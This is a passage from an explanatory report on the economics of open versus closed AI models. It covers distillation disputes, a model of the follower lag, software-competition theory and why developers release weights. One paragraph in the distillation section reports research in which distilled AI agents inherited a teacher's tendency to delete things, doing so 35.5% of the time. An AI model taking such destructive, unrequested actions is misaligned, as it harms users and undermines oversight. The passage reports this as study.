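Better chips make each operation cheaper, but they do not reduce the number of operations, so they cannot explain the elevenfold difference. Chips probably make it harder for Chinese companies to keep up, because the United States restricts exports of the best ones. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing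 capacity as the United States. Chinese developers can partly make up for this by renting chips through cloud companies.

Open developers can also build on one another's models. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the American start-up Thinking Machines used outputs of Kimi K2.5 for its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much progress now comes from further training after a model's release. Anyone can do that training if the weights are open. Building on one another's models probably helps the weaker open developers catch up with the best open one more than it helps the best one catch up with the closed frontier, though neither effect has been measured.

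### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the original technical sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model normally reveal only the finished text, not these probabilities, but a rival can still collect thousands of worked solutions and train its own model to imitate them.

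A model can improve much more by training on another model's written reasoning than on its answers alone. In an experiment from *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model solved under 1% of a set of school maths problems. Training on questions and answers raised this to 3%, while training on the written reasoning of GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. Some of that gain may come from learning how to lay out a solution. The reasoning added little on harder problems, where the Llama model scored 11% after training on answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on reasoning.

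Larger distilled models retain more of the original model's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, while a Qwen model distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models also tend to retain less factual knowledge, and they can do well on the benchmarks they were built for but worse on other tasks. Size is less of a limit for the strongest open models, which are far larger.

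Student models can also pick up unwanted behavior from their teachers. In one test from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the students of a teacher that tended to delete things deleted them 35.5% of the time, against a baseline of 1.2%.

Distillation cannot easily replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems that a program can check and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to make these attempts itself. Beren (2026), who works at the AI developer Zyphra, makes this his main argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He writes that distilled examples give a model a good start, but that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, which requires well-designed tasks and reliable checking. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any worked examples to start from, and it could reason, though it was less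 efficient and somewhat odd.

However, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that developers also use stronger models to clean training data and to grade a student model's attempts. Grading matters most when no simple program can check the answer, such as when the student has rewritten a large piece of software. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that such grading adds much. He thinks the grades are too noisy and the best closed models cost too much to use on that scale (*How distillation is used today*).

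Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. In one example, Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

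### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its use on this scale and in breach of the American companies' terms. They call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and say that it made development much faster and cheaper.

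The agencies infer its importance from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of data a company collects does not show how much its models improved. Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two for later versions, but not in that period and not for the R1 released in January 2025.

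The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July. A few weeks might be enough for a last round of fine-tuning, so Moonshot could have used the data without gaining much from it.

In February, Anthropic had reported 13 million exchanges between Claude and MiniMax, 3.4 million with Moonshot and only 150,000 with DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together got 150 to 400 billion tokens from these exchanges. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of worked examples used to train Olmo 3, and he thought it could improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek's exchanges were too few to matter. Anthropic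 can see only the use of its own models, though, so the total across all American companies may be much larger.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. This account comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The defence is partly right, since distillation is legal and American developers routinely distil their own models. But it does not address OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on using their outputs to train competing systems.

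The documents show that distillation is common. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve a Qwen model. Most of the documented cases involve small or specialised models, so they reveal little about the strongest ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two other people Reuters interviewed, who know how Chinese developers work, called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

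CNAS supports the American side by arguing that companies in a fiercely competitive market would hardly put so much effort into distillation if it were not worthwhile. It adds that China has few companies selling expert-written training data, which may mean that developers depend on American models instead. Beren thinks China has few such companies, even though it has plenty of mathematicians, doctors and other experts, because distillation is cheaper and easier than paying them to write out solutions, as American developers do. If he is right, losing access to American models would raise costs without stopping progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent companies, because large ones such as ByteDance have valuable data of their own.

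A direct test would mean training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders do not have the data. On present evidence, distillation is probably the largest advantage that followers have over leaders, but no one has shown that it explains most of the catch-up. Open models could also follow closely before the campaigns in the advisory began. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, though Meta had far more compute than the Chinese companies.

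### A simple model of the lag

A small invented model shows how these channels could produce a steady lag. Suppose that the leader gains $v$ points a month and that the follower closes a share $k$ of the gap each month. If the gap is $G$ points, its monthly change is

$$\Delta G = v - kG.$$

The gap $G$ stops changing when the follower's monthly gain, $kG$, equals the leader's, $v$, so it settles at $v/k$ points. The leader covers that distance in $1/k$ months, which is the lag. With $v = 2$ and $k = 0.25$, the gap is 8 points and the lag is four months. If the gap were 20 points, the follower would gain 5 points in the next month and the leader 2, so the gap would shrink. If it were 4 points, the follower would gain only 1 point to the leader's 2, and the gap would grow.

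If the leader's speed doubles to 4 points a month, the gap gradually doubles to 16 points, but the lag returns to four months. Before that, the lag briefly dips to a little over three months, because the follower is still catching up with progress the leader made at the old, slower speed. So a shorter lag just after a burst of progress doesn't prove that followers have become better at copying.

The model can also be used to quantify the dispute over distillation, assuming that the channels add up to $k$. If distillation provides a fifth of $k$, losing it would lengthen the lag from four months to five. If it provides more than half, the lag would grow to more than eight months, but in both cases the follower would keep following.

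The values $v = 2$ and $k = 0.25$ reproduce Epoch AI's averages, but the closed frontier has risen only about half as fast as that $v$. At the slower speed, a steady gap of 8 points implies a $k$ of about 0.14 and a lag of seven months.

The model's most important omission is the follower's own research. If the follower also gains $u$ points a month independently, the gap settles at $(v-u)/k$. With $u = 1$, $v = 2$ and $k = 0.25$, the gap is 4 points and the lag is two months. If the leader's speed doubles while $u$ stays the same, the gap grows to 12 points and the lag to three months. The lag stays constant only if followers progress solely by catching up, or if their own research speeds up in proportion to the leader's. Automated AI research could therefore lengthen the lag if the leaders have more of it.

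The model also treats $k$ as fixed, although it depends on how much compute followers have and on what leaders publish or sell. A single $k$ cannot describe every skill, since the lag in hacking is longer than the lag in coding. Real AI systems arrive in jumps, after training runs that take months. A follower in this model can never overtake the leader, because it has less to copy the closer it gets. To take the lead, it would need to do research faster than the leader.

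## Can a paid product and a free rival both survive?

A paid product and a free rival can both survive if the paid one stays better and enough buyers will pay for the difference. Economists worked this out in the 2000s by studying software, especially the competition between Windows and Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and companies write together. Their economic models show why a closed AI developer can charge for a lead of a few months. They are less helpful in explaining who pays for the free product or whether a small lead earns enough to train the next AI model.

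### What a quality lead is worth

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006), in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, modelled a market in which a company that maximises its profit competes with a product that costs nothing. Everyone agrees that the paid product is better, but some people care about quality more than others. Imagine all the buyers in a line, from the most demanding at position 0 to the least demanding at position 1. The buyer at position $q$ values Windows at $a_W(1-q)$ and Linux at $a_L(1-q)$, where $a_W$ and $a_L$ are the qualities of the two products. If Windows costs $p$, one buyer in the line is indifferent between them:

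$$a_W(1-q) - p = a_L(1-q).$$

Writing $b$ for the difference in quality, $a_W - a_L$, gives

$$p = b(1-q).$$

Everyone ahead of the indifferent buyer pays for Windows, so $q$ is also the share of buyers who choose it. The price depends on how much better Windows is than Linux, not on the quality of Windows by itself. If Linux catches up, $b$ falls to zero and nobody pays for Windows.

Suppose a closed model has a quality of 100, a free open model has a quality of 80, and neither costs anything to run. The closed developer's revenue per potential buyer is $20q(1-q)$, which reaches its maximum of 5 when the price is 10 and half the buyers pay. Without the open model, buyers would choose between the closed model and nothing, so $b$ would be 100. The table also shows the results if the open model improves to 90, and the revenue left in each case after a training cost of 4.

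| Free rival's quality | Lead ($b$) | Best price | Revenue | Profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100 | 50 | 25 | 21 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Half the buyers pay in all three cases, so the free model reduces the developer's price but not its number of customers. Buyers' total gain, after subtracting what they pay, rises from 12.5 without a rival to 42.5 with a rival of quality 80, because the half who pay get a lower price and the other half get a free model instead of nothing.

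The best revenue is always $b/4$, so the developer needs a lead of at least 16, four times its training cost, to break even. A constant lag in months does not guarantee a lead that large, because the lead shrinks when progress slows. With a four-month lag, the developer makes a profit if the frontier rises by 5 quality points a month (a lead of 20) and a loss if it rises by 2.5 (a lead of 10). Quality in this model means what buyers will pay for, and a higher benchmark score may be worth a lot to a programmer but nothing to someone who wants a recipe.

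Competition from another closed developer can cut revenue much further. If a second closed model with a quality of 98 joins the example with qualities of 100 and 80, and each closed developer sets its best price given the other's, the leader's price falls from 10 to about 1.3 and its revenue from 5 to about 0.8. Neither closed developer could then pay to train its model. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models of similar quality at far higher prices than this example implies, their customers must also care about differences that a single quality score leaves out.

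### Windows and Linux over many years

The one-period example takes the lead as given. In the full model, the lead depends on each product's installed base, the number of people who already use it. A larger base makes a product better because more users report faults and more companies write programs for it. Each period a new group of buyers arrives, and the benefit from past users fades at a rate $\delta$. If all the newcomers chose Windows, its base would grow until it reached $1/\delta$, where losses equal additions.

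Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat assume that Linux gains more from each user, since its users can repair the code themselves. Each Linux user counts $s$ times as much as a Windows user, with $s$ greater than 1. The quality difference $b$ rises and falls with the weighted balance of the two bases,

$$y = y_W - s\,y_L.$$

If Microsoft charged the price that maximizes its profit in a single period, half of each group of newcomers would choose Windows and half Linux. The two bases would become equally large, but Linux would gain more from its base, overtake Windows and push Microsoft out of the market. Microsoft can prevent this by charging less now to keep its lead. If $s$ is 3, for example, it can hold the balance at zero by winning three quarters of the newcomers, which requires a price of $b/4$ instead of $b/2$.

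Proposition 2 of the paper gives the condition for survival. Let $y_0$ be the balance at which the two products are equally good. Microsoft can stay in the market if

$$y_0 < \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The right-hand side is the best balance that Microsoft could reach by giving Windows away to everyone. If even that would not keep Windows ahead of Linux, Microsoft has to leave the market. The learning advantage $s$ does not appear in the condition, and by Proposition 4, Windows keeps a quality lead even if $s$ grows without limit. This is because Linux benefits from learning only when people use it, and Microsoft can set a price low enough that few people do.

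But Microsoft may earn very little this way. With the balance at zero and a lead of 20, it can charge 5 if $s$ is 3 and collects 3.75 per period. If $s$ is 9, it has to win nine tenths of the newcomers, which means charging 2 and collecting 1.8. Neither amount covers a development cost of 4 per period, which the one-period price did cover. The main model has no such cost. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat note that adding one makes Microsoft more likely to leave eventually, although it would still last longer than if it ignored the future.

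The result also changes if some customers will never buy the paid product. If a tenth of newcomers insist on Linux, Microsoft can win at most nine tenths. Linux then ends up with the larger weighted base if $s$ is above 9, even if Windows is free. The paper's example is governments that require open-source software. In data on 22 countries, Linux did better against Windows where public bodies promoted open source, though they may have promoted it because it was already popular there. The equivalent in AI would be companies that must keep their data on their own machines and governments that refuse to depend on a foreign supplier.

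The seller of a paid product can benefit from some of the people who use it without paying. Pirated copies of Windows added to its number of users, and across 45 countries in 2001, Linux did slightly worse where piracy was more common, though the relationship was weak. Free versions of ChatGPT and Claude may help their developers in the same way, although these developers, unlike a seller whose product is pirated, choose how much to give away.

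The model shows when the paid product can survive. It doesn't show when the free one can, because it assumes that someone will keep developing Linux.

### Companies that choose to be open

*Industry equilibrium with open-source and proprietary firms* (Llanes and de Elejalde, 2013) studies a market in which the open producers also want to make money. Each company first decides whether to be open or closed, then how much to invest and what to charge. All of them sell a main product, such as a database, together with a complement, such as technical support. Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, is an open company of this kind. According to the 2009 working paper, it spent $130 million on research and development in its 2009 financial year and took in $652 million from subscriptions and training.

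Open companies pool their work on the main product. If company $i$ invests $x_i$, the quality of its main product is

$$\ln(x_i) \ \text{if closed}, \qquad \ln\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{open}} x_j\Big) \ \text{if open}.$$

The logarithm means each extra dollar adds less quality than the one before. Every company's complement has quality $\ln(x_i)$, because a company that works on the product also learns how to support it.

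Pooling saves the open companies from duplicating work, but it also tempts each of them to leave the work to the others, since its own investment improves their products too. Which effect is stronger depends on how much buyers value the main product compared with the complement. If the complement matters enough, a company gets most of its investment back through better support for its own customers, and all the companies choose to be open. If buyers care mostly about the main product, open and closed companies coexist, and neither kind would gain by switching. The closed companies are few and large, and they sell better products at higher prices than the many small open ones, which spend less on development.

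There is also a range in between where every company is open, even though a closed one would make a better product. They stay open because a closed company would have to pay for all the development alone.

In one of the working paper's examples, buyers value only the main product, and six of ten companies choose to be open. Solving the model's equations for this case gives each closed company about 17% of the market and each open one about 5%. Each open company invests about 4% as much as a closed one, and the six open companies together invest about a fifth as much as a single closed company.

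The AI market looks similar, with a few large closed developers at the frontier and a larger number of open ones a few months behind. The developers' sizes also fit the theory, in which a company that starts with more technology has more to lose by sharing it. Similarly, *Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) finds that when two companies compete, the one with the worse product is generally more willing to open some of it. But this fit is weak evidence that the theory is right about AI, because open AI developers hardly pool their work. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba learn from one another's papers and models, but they have no shared model that improves whenever one of them invests in it.

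Two extensions of the model are less encouraging for open developers. In the first, fewer companies choose to be open as the open products become more alike, and if the products are alike enough, every company may stay closed. Hosts of the same open AI model sell almost the same thing, so they compete on little besides price and speed. In the second, customers can combine any complement with any main product, which raises the closed company's share and profit relative to the open ones. Support for Linux is of little use to someone who runs Windows, but a cloud company's computers can run almost any AI model. Cloud computing may therefore be a weaker reason to open an AI model than support was to open software.

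### What the licence requires

Open-source licences differ in whether people who improve the software must share their improvements. A permissive licence, such as BSD or MIT, lets a company add its own code and keep the result closed. A share-alike or "copyleft" licence, such as the GPL that Linux uses, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish it on the same terms.

In a model by von Engelhardt (2010), in *Quality Competition or Quality Cooperation?*, this difference can decide whether companies write any open code at all. The companies first write software, then sell it together with their own products, such as phones. Let $g$ measure how easily one company's product can replace another's, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With $n$ companies, a permissive licence and no volunteers, companies write open code only if

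$$g < \frac{2}{n+2}.$$

With ten companies, $g$ has to be below 0.17, and with a hundred, below 0.02, so companies contribute only if they hardly compete. If their products are similar, code that one company gives away helps the others take its customers. Under a permissive licence, each company then does better by using whatever is free and keeping its own work closed. A share-alike licence removes that option, so some companies keep writing open code however similar their products are.

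Even then, the open companies tend to be small. In von Engelhardt's calculations for a hundred companies with almost identical products, fewer than half the companies are closed, but the closed ones have at least 80% of the market and offer better quality.

This economic model predicts that AI companies will not release their weights, because they compete directly, volunteers do not train their AI models, and many of the licences are permissive. Yet companies keep releasing weights, so they must gain something the economic model leaves out, such as customers for another product or influence over the tools other people build.

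Share-alike terms would probably not change much, because people often ignore them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from datasets to models and on to software. Only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a model with the same kind of licence. Permissive terms lasted much better, and 82.8% of models and 91.9% of software kept them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences also change as people adapt one another's models, usually from commercial or restrictive terms to permissive or copyleft ones. In some cases a ban on commercial use disappeared.

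Developers have added other conditions to their licences instead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with unrestricted licences have lost download share to models with acceptable-use policies. These policies restrict what people may do with a model, but do not by themselves require them to share what they add. Even a strict share-alike licence on weights would cover only copies and adaptations, so a rival could learn a training method from the model's technical paper and use it in a closed model without any obligation under the licence.

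### Who improves an open model

Volunteers have not yet been able to replace companies in training large models. Some projects pool computers over the internet, but by mid-2025 they had mainly shown that the method works and had not produced especially good models, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a large public training run for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 370 times as many parameters.

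Linux depends on volunteers less than people often think. In a survey that Llanes and de Elejalde cite, 73.5% of the developers of Linux for devices such as phones worked for companies and contributed 90% of the investment in code. The bigger difference from AI is how improvements accumulate. Linux's maintainers can add a company's fix to the next version, so everyone benefits from it.

Open AI models also attract a lot of outside work. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. But an adaptation for, say, legal documents changes the weights of one model, and Alibaba usually can't just add it to the next Qwen, which has new weights. Alibaba can still learn from what people build, and the software for running Qwen improves much as Linux does. In the Windows model, $s$ is probably lower for open AI models than for Linux, because each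 user adds less to the product's quality. Closed developers may even learn more from their users, because they can see how people use their models, while a developer that publishes weights can't see what happens on other people's computers.

This makes it easier for a closed developer to stay ahead than it was for Microsoft, and it also makes the open side less secure. If a company that contributes to Linux went bankrupt, the other contributors could carry on with the same code. If Moonshot went bankrupt, anyone could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, but somebody else would have to pay to develop an open successor.

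### How long customers stay

An AI model loses market share far faster than an operating system does. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, even though its weights stayed the same and its price hardly changed. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the share it lost.

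In the Windows model, such a fast decline would make survival difficult. Translated roughly into that model, a decay rate of 3.2 a year, the paper's central estimate for a single version, limits the installed base to less than four months' worth of customers. But a developer's advantage lasts longer than a single version's. When one developer moves ahead of the others, its lead in capability shrinks by 40 to 50% a year, and the extra revenue shows no measurable decline within the first year because newer versions replace old ones. At the equivalent decay rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year, the base could reach about one and a half to two years' worth of customers.

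OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily customers leave. Its users can switch models by changing one line of text, yet even they take about five and a half weeks to get halfway through a switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data and probably move more slowly. On the other hand, many customers never commit to one model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter often used several at once.

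Xu and colleagues describe a possible AI version of the installed base. A company that builds a product on a model learns how that model behaves, which mistakes it makes and how to write instructions for it. The next model from the same family then takes less work to adopt than a rival's. A developer can therefore gain by charging little at first, as Microsoft does in the Windows model, so that customers build up experience and stay. The strategy works less well if what customers build up is also useful with other models, and much of it, such as test cases and cleaned-up data, seems likely to be.

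Closed developers have kept customers mostly by releasing better models, and much less by cutting prices. On OpenRouter, they changed a model version's list price in under 5% of months. The price of a given level of capability still fell by 71% a year, because new models offered more capability per dollar.

A developer that competes this way has to keep paying for training. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, if 60% of revenue is left after running costs, a version must reach annualized revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its training cost within a month of launch to recover that cost. Several versions often share one expensive first stage of training, so no single version has to recover the full cost of that stage. But the requirement is still much harsher than it was for Windows, because Microsoft could sell each major version for years. Under the paper's model, a closed developer that stopped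 releasing new versions while its rivals continued would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

Open models account for only part of this pressure. If the closed developers all stopped improving at the same time, each would still lose about 41% of its share to the alternatives within a year. This figure is an uncertain measure of competition from open models, because the alternatives in the estimate are mostly free trial versions and small models, while the paid versions of leading open models that hosts sell are counted as ordinary competitors. Still, it fits the earlier example, in which adding a second closed developer removed most of the revenue the leader still earned alongside the free model.

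### Running costs

Open models are free to download, but running them costs money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. People who choose the American model must think its work is worth at least $9.50 an hour more. That difference is small compared with a programmer's wage, but it adds up for a company that runs thousands of AI agents day and night.

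Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat point out that running costs do not change the closed developer's profit if they are the same for both models. In the example with qualities of 100 and 80, if each model costs 10 to run, a host charges 10 for the open model and the closed developer charges 20. Half the buyers still choose the closed model, and its developer still earns 5 before training costs.

A difference in running costs matters a great deal. If the closed model costs $d$ more to run than the open one, its best profit before training is

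$$\frac{(b-d)^2}{4b}.$$

With a lead of 20, if the closed model costs 6 more to run than the open one, 35% of buyers choose it and its developer's profit falls from 5, the equal-cost figure, to 2.45. If it costs 6 less, 65% choose it and the profit rises to 8.45. The closed developer could survive a shrinking quality lead by running its models more cheaply than hosts run open ones. Microsoft had no such option against Linux, which cost nothing to copy. List prices don't show who has the cost advantage, because they include profit margins that closed developers keep secret.

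### The price of a four-month lead

Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a closed model with a four-month lead could charge roughly 1.6 to 4 times as much as an open one and still match its usage. On their scale of capability, the frontier rises by 1.03 units a year, and each extra unit multiplies a model's share of usage by about 15. A four-month lead is therefore about a third of a unit, which multiplies the share by 2.6 if prices are equal. Higher prices reduce the share, and the range is wide because estimates of how strongly they do so vary by a factor of three.

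The lead is worth more in some uses than in others. In programming, an extra unit of capability multiplies a model's share by about 20. For trivia questions, the multiple is less than 2, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Closed developers should therefore find it easiest to charge high prices for programming, while cheap open models take over the tasks that both kinds of model can do well enough. If the market splits this way, open and closed models could coexist for a long time even if the lag grew.

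The theories disagree about what would happen if open models caught up completely. In the Windows model, a closed developer without a quality lead earns nothing, while in the model by Llanes and de Elejalde it keeps the customers who prefer its product. Zhang and colleagues found no clear preference for open or closed models among OpenRouter's customers once capability and price were equal. A closed developer would therefore have to keep those customers with something other than the model, such as better software around it or a brand they trust.

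## When does a developer gain by releasing its weights?

A developer gains by releasing its weights when it has few sales to lose and earns money from something other than the model. These conditions fit companies behind the frontier more often than the leader, and most economic theories of AI releases predict that laggards open their models while leaders keep theirs closed. The theories differ on how closer competition affects this choice, and they barely cover markets where several open developers undercut one another.

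### What a release costs and what it may bring

A developer has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to publish a model's weights, so only the consequences of the release matter. The most obvious is lost sales, because customers can get the same model from a cheaper host. The developer loses little, though, if it lacks the computing capacity to serve those customers itself. Moonshot, for example, paused new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 in July because demand had outrun its capacity, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

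A developer also has less to lose from releasing a model's weights as the model ages. Customers move to newer versions within months, so a developer that sells access for three months before releasing the weights has probably already earned much of the model's total revenue. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes older and smaller open models as a kind of free sample that builds a market for the paid ones.

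A release also helps rivals, who can study the weights and build on them. Rivals can already distil a closed model through its API, so the disadvantage to the developer is only the additional help that the weights give them.

By releasing the weights, the developer also gives up control. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that closed access protects subscription income, customers' dependence on the developer, data about how people use the model, and control over the products built on it. The developer also can't stop anyone from misusing weights it has published. But most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people, so the developer may give it little thought unless the law makes it pay for that harm. A developer acting in its own interest can therefore release more than is good for society, or withhold more to protect its income.

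Releasing weights can raise a developer's sales of complementary products such as cloud computing. Outsiders may improve the model or the software around it, and wide use can make the developer's tools a standard. A release can also improve the developer's reputation, which makes hiring easier. Finally, it can force a rival to charge less for its main product, which helps a developer that competes with that rival in other markets.

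There is some evidence for this last effect. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that closed developers cut prices measurably after each major open release. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have set the level for Chinese APIs since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to DeepSeek. However, AI prices fall quickly anyway, so some of those cuts might have come without the releases. A closed developer's total business can also grow despite cheaper rivals. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the four leading American developers' closed models fell from 64% to 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, but their volume grew almost fortyfold.

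Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated these costs and benefits using data from Hugging Face, the main download site for open models. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to later benefits. People who adapt an open model generate knowledge that the developer uses to improve its next one, which then attracts more users.

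The long-term benefit in this estimate is mostly inferred. Jamison and Yu assume that developers chose the degree of openness that was best for them, so they attribute whatever the short-term benefits don't explain to later ones. If some developers released weights by mistake or for political reasons, the method would also attribute those decisions to future benefits.

### The complement argument and where it fails

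The best-known reason for a company to give away something expensive comes from programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), which says that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". That is, they try to make the goods people buy alongside their products interchangeable, so that those goods sell for little more than they cost to make. IBM published the specifications of its personal computer so that anyone could make add-on cards for it. Microsoft licensed its operating system to every computer maker, which made computers cheap and raised demand for the operating system.

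Spolsky used this to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and customers who spent less on software could spend more on consultants.

The argument has several weak points, and most of Spolsky's own examples of failure have an equivalent in AI. Sun, a computer maker, promoted free software to sell more machines, but it also developed Java, which let programs run on any company's machines and gave customers less reason to buy Sun's. A cloud company faces a similar risk. Offering its best model only on its own cloud gives customers a reason to go there, and releasing the weights removes that reason.

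In July 2026 a coalition of technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. The copy published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights create competition in cloud computing, chips and applications as well as among model developers. If so, the signatories that sell cloud computing and chips are inviting competition into their own markets, as Sun did. They may expect growth in demand to make up for it, or they may not expect much new competition in chips.

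Free products also fail to replace paid ones when switching is a nuisance. Sun gave away an office suite, and most people stayed with Microsoft Office. AI models are easier to swap, at least for some customers. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

The company also has to sell enough of the complement. Suppose a release adds $1 billion a year to spending on cloud computing, and 40% of this is profit. A cloud company with 30% of the market gains $120 million a year, while one with 3% gains $12 million, although the model cost both the same to train. And the complement has to be good enough to sell. Netscape gave away its web browser to promote its server software, but the server software did badly and Netscape's new owner dropped it.

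The argument's most important weakness for AI in 2026 is that the complement may already be cheap. Microsoft built its Xbox from standard PC parts because it expected their prices to keep falling, but competition had already pushed those prices close to cost. Similarly, once several good open models exist, one more does little to lower the price of AI. Nvidia sells chips for running Kimi whether or not it releases its own model. The argument therefore explains why sellers of complements want open models to exist, but each would prefer someone else to pay for training them.

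The argument about complements also implies that companies with nothing else to sell should stay closed. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said start-ups were unlikely to release their models because the model is all they have. Moonshot and Z.ai are counterexamples, so complements can't be the only motive.

### Weak models open, strong models closed

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a developer that makes a general model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for legal work. The developer chooses a degree of openness $x$ between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). The model has quality $a_0$ at first and $a_1$ after the specialist has worked on it. Without regulation, the developer earns

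$$\big[\,r\,x + m\,(1-x)\,\big]\,a_1 \;-\; a_0\,x \;-\; c\,a_1(1-x).$$

The term in brackets is what the developer earns per unit of final quality, which is a gain in reputation, $r$, if the model is open and a share $m$ of the revenue if it is closed. The next term is the cost of documenting the model and releasing it safely, which Qiu and colleagues assume is higher for better models. The last term is the cost of running the model for customers, which users pay themselves if the model is open.

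Suppose the running cost $c$ is 0.1, the reputation gain $r$ is 0.9 and the revenue share $m$ is 0.5. The specialist gains by raising the quality of a fully open model by 0.45, but can't improve a closed one. The developer therefore earns $0.9(a_0 + 0.45) - a_0$ if it opens the model and $0.4a_0$ if it doesn't.

| Initial quality | Earnings if fully open | Earnings if closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.08 |
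| 2 | 0.205 | 0.8 |

A developer earns almost five times as much from the weak model by opening it as by keeping it closed, because the specialist more than triples its quality. The strong model's quality also rises by 0.45 points, but this matters much less because customers would pay for that model anyway. The developer earns the same either way when the model's initial quality is 0.81. With these numbers, partial openness never earns more than the better of fully open and fully closed, although it can with other numbers.

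The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of release. If releasing a strong model cost nothing, the developer in this example would earn more by releasing its model than by keeping it closed, at every level of quality. Strong models would then stay closed only if the reputation gain were smaller. With a gain of 0.2, for instance, the developer would close any model with an initial quality above 0.45.

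A reputation gain of 0.9 is also generous. The developer of the weak model earns more by releasing it only if the gain is at least 0.43, and the paper's examples of regulation use 0.1 or 0.15. So the theory gives a good reason why strong models stay closed, but it explains the release of weak ones only if reputation is worth a lot or a partial release is enough.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, studied companies' past release decisions and found that a model 10 points ahead of its rivals was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. This fits Qiu and colleagues' prediction, but the difference is modest, and a company's general policy could account for part of it.

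In Habibi's own theory, a developer that releases its weights earns less from selling access at first but later benefits from outside research. Language models are useful to companies in many fields, so a release prompts research that the developer could not have done alone. Habibi finds that research activity did increase after one advanced model became open. A bigger lead raises the immediate income from selling access, which favours staying closed.

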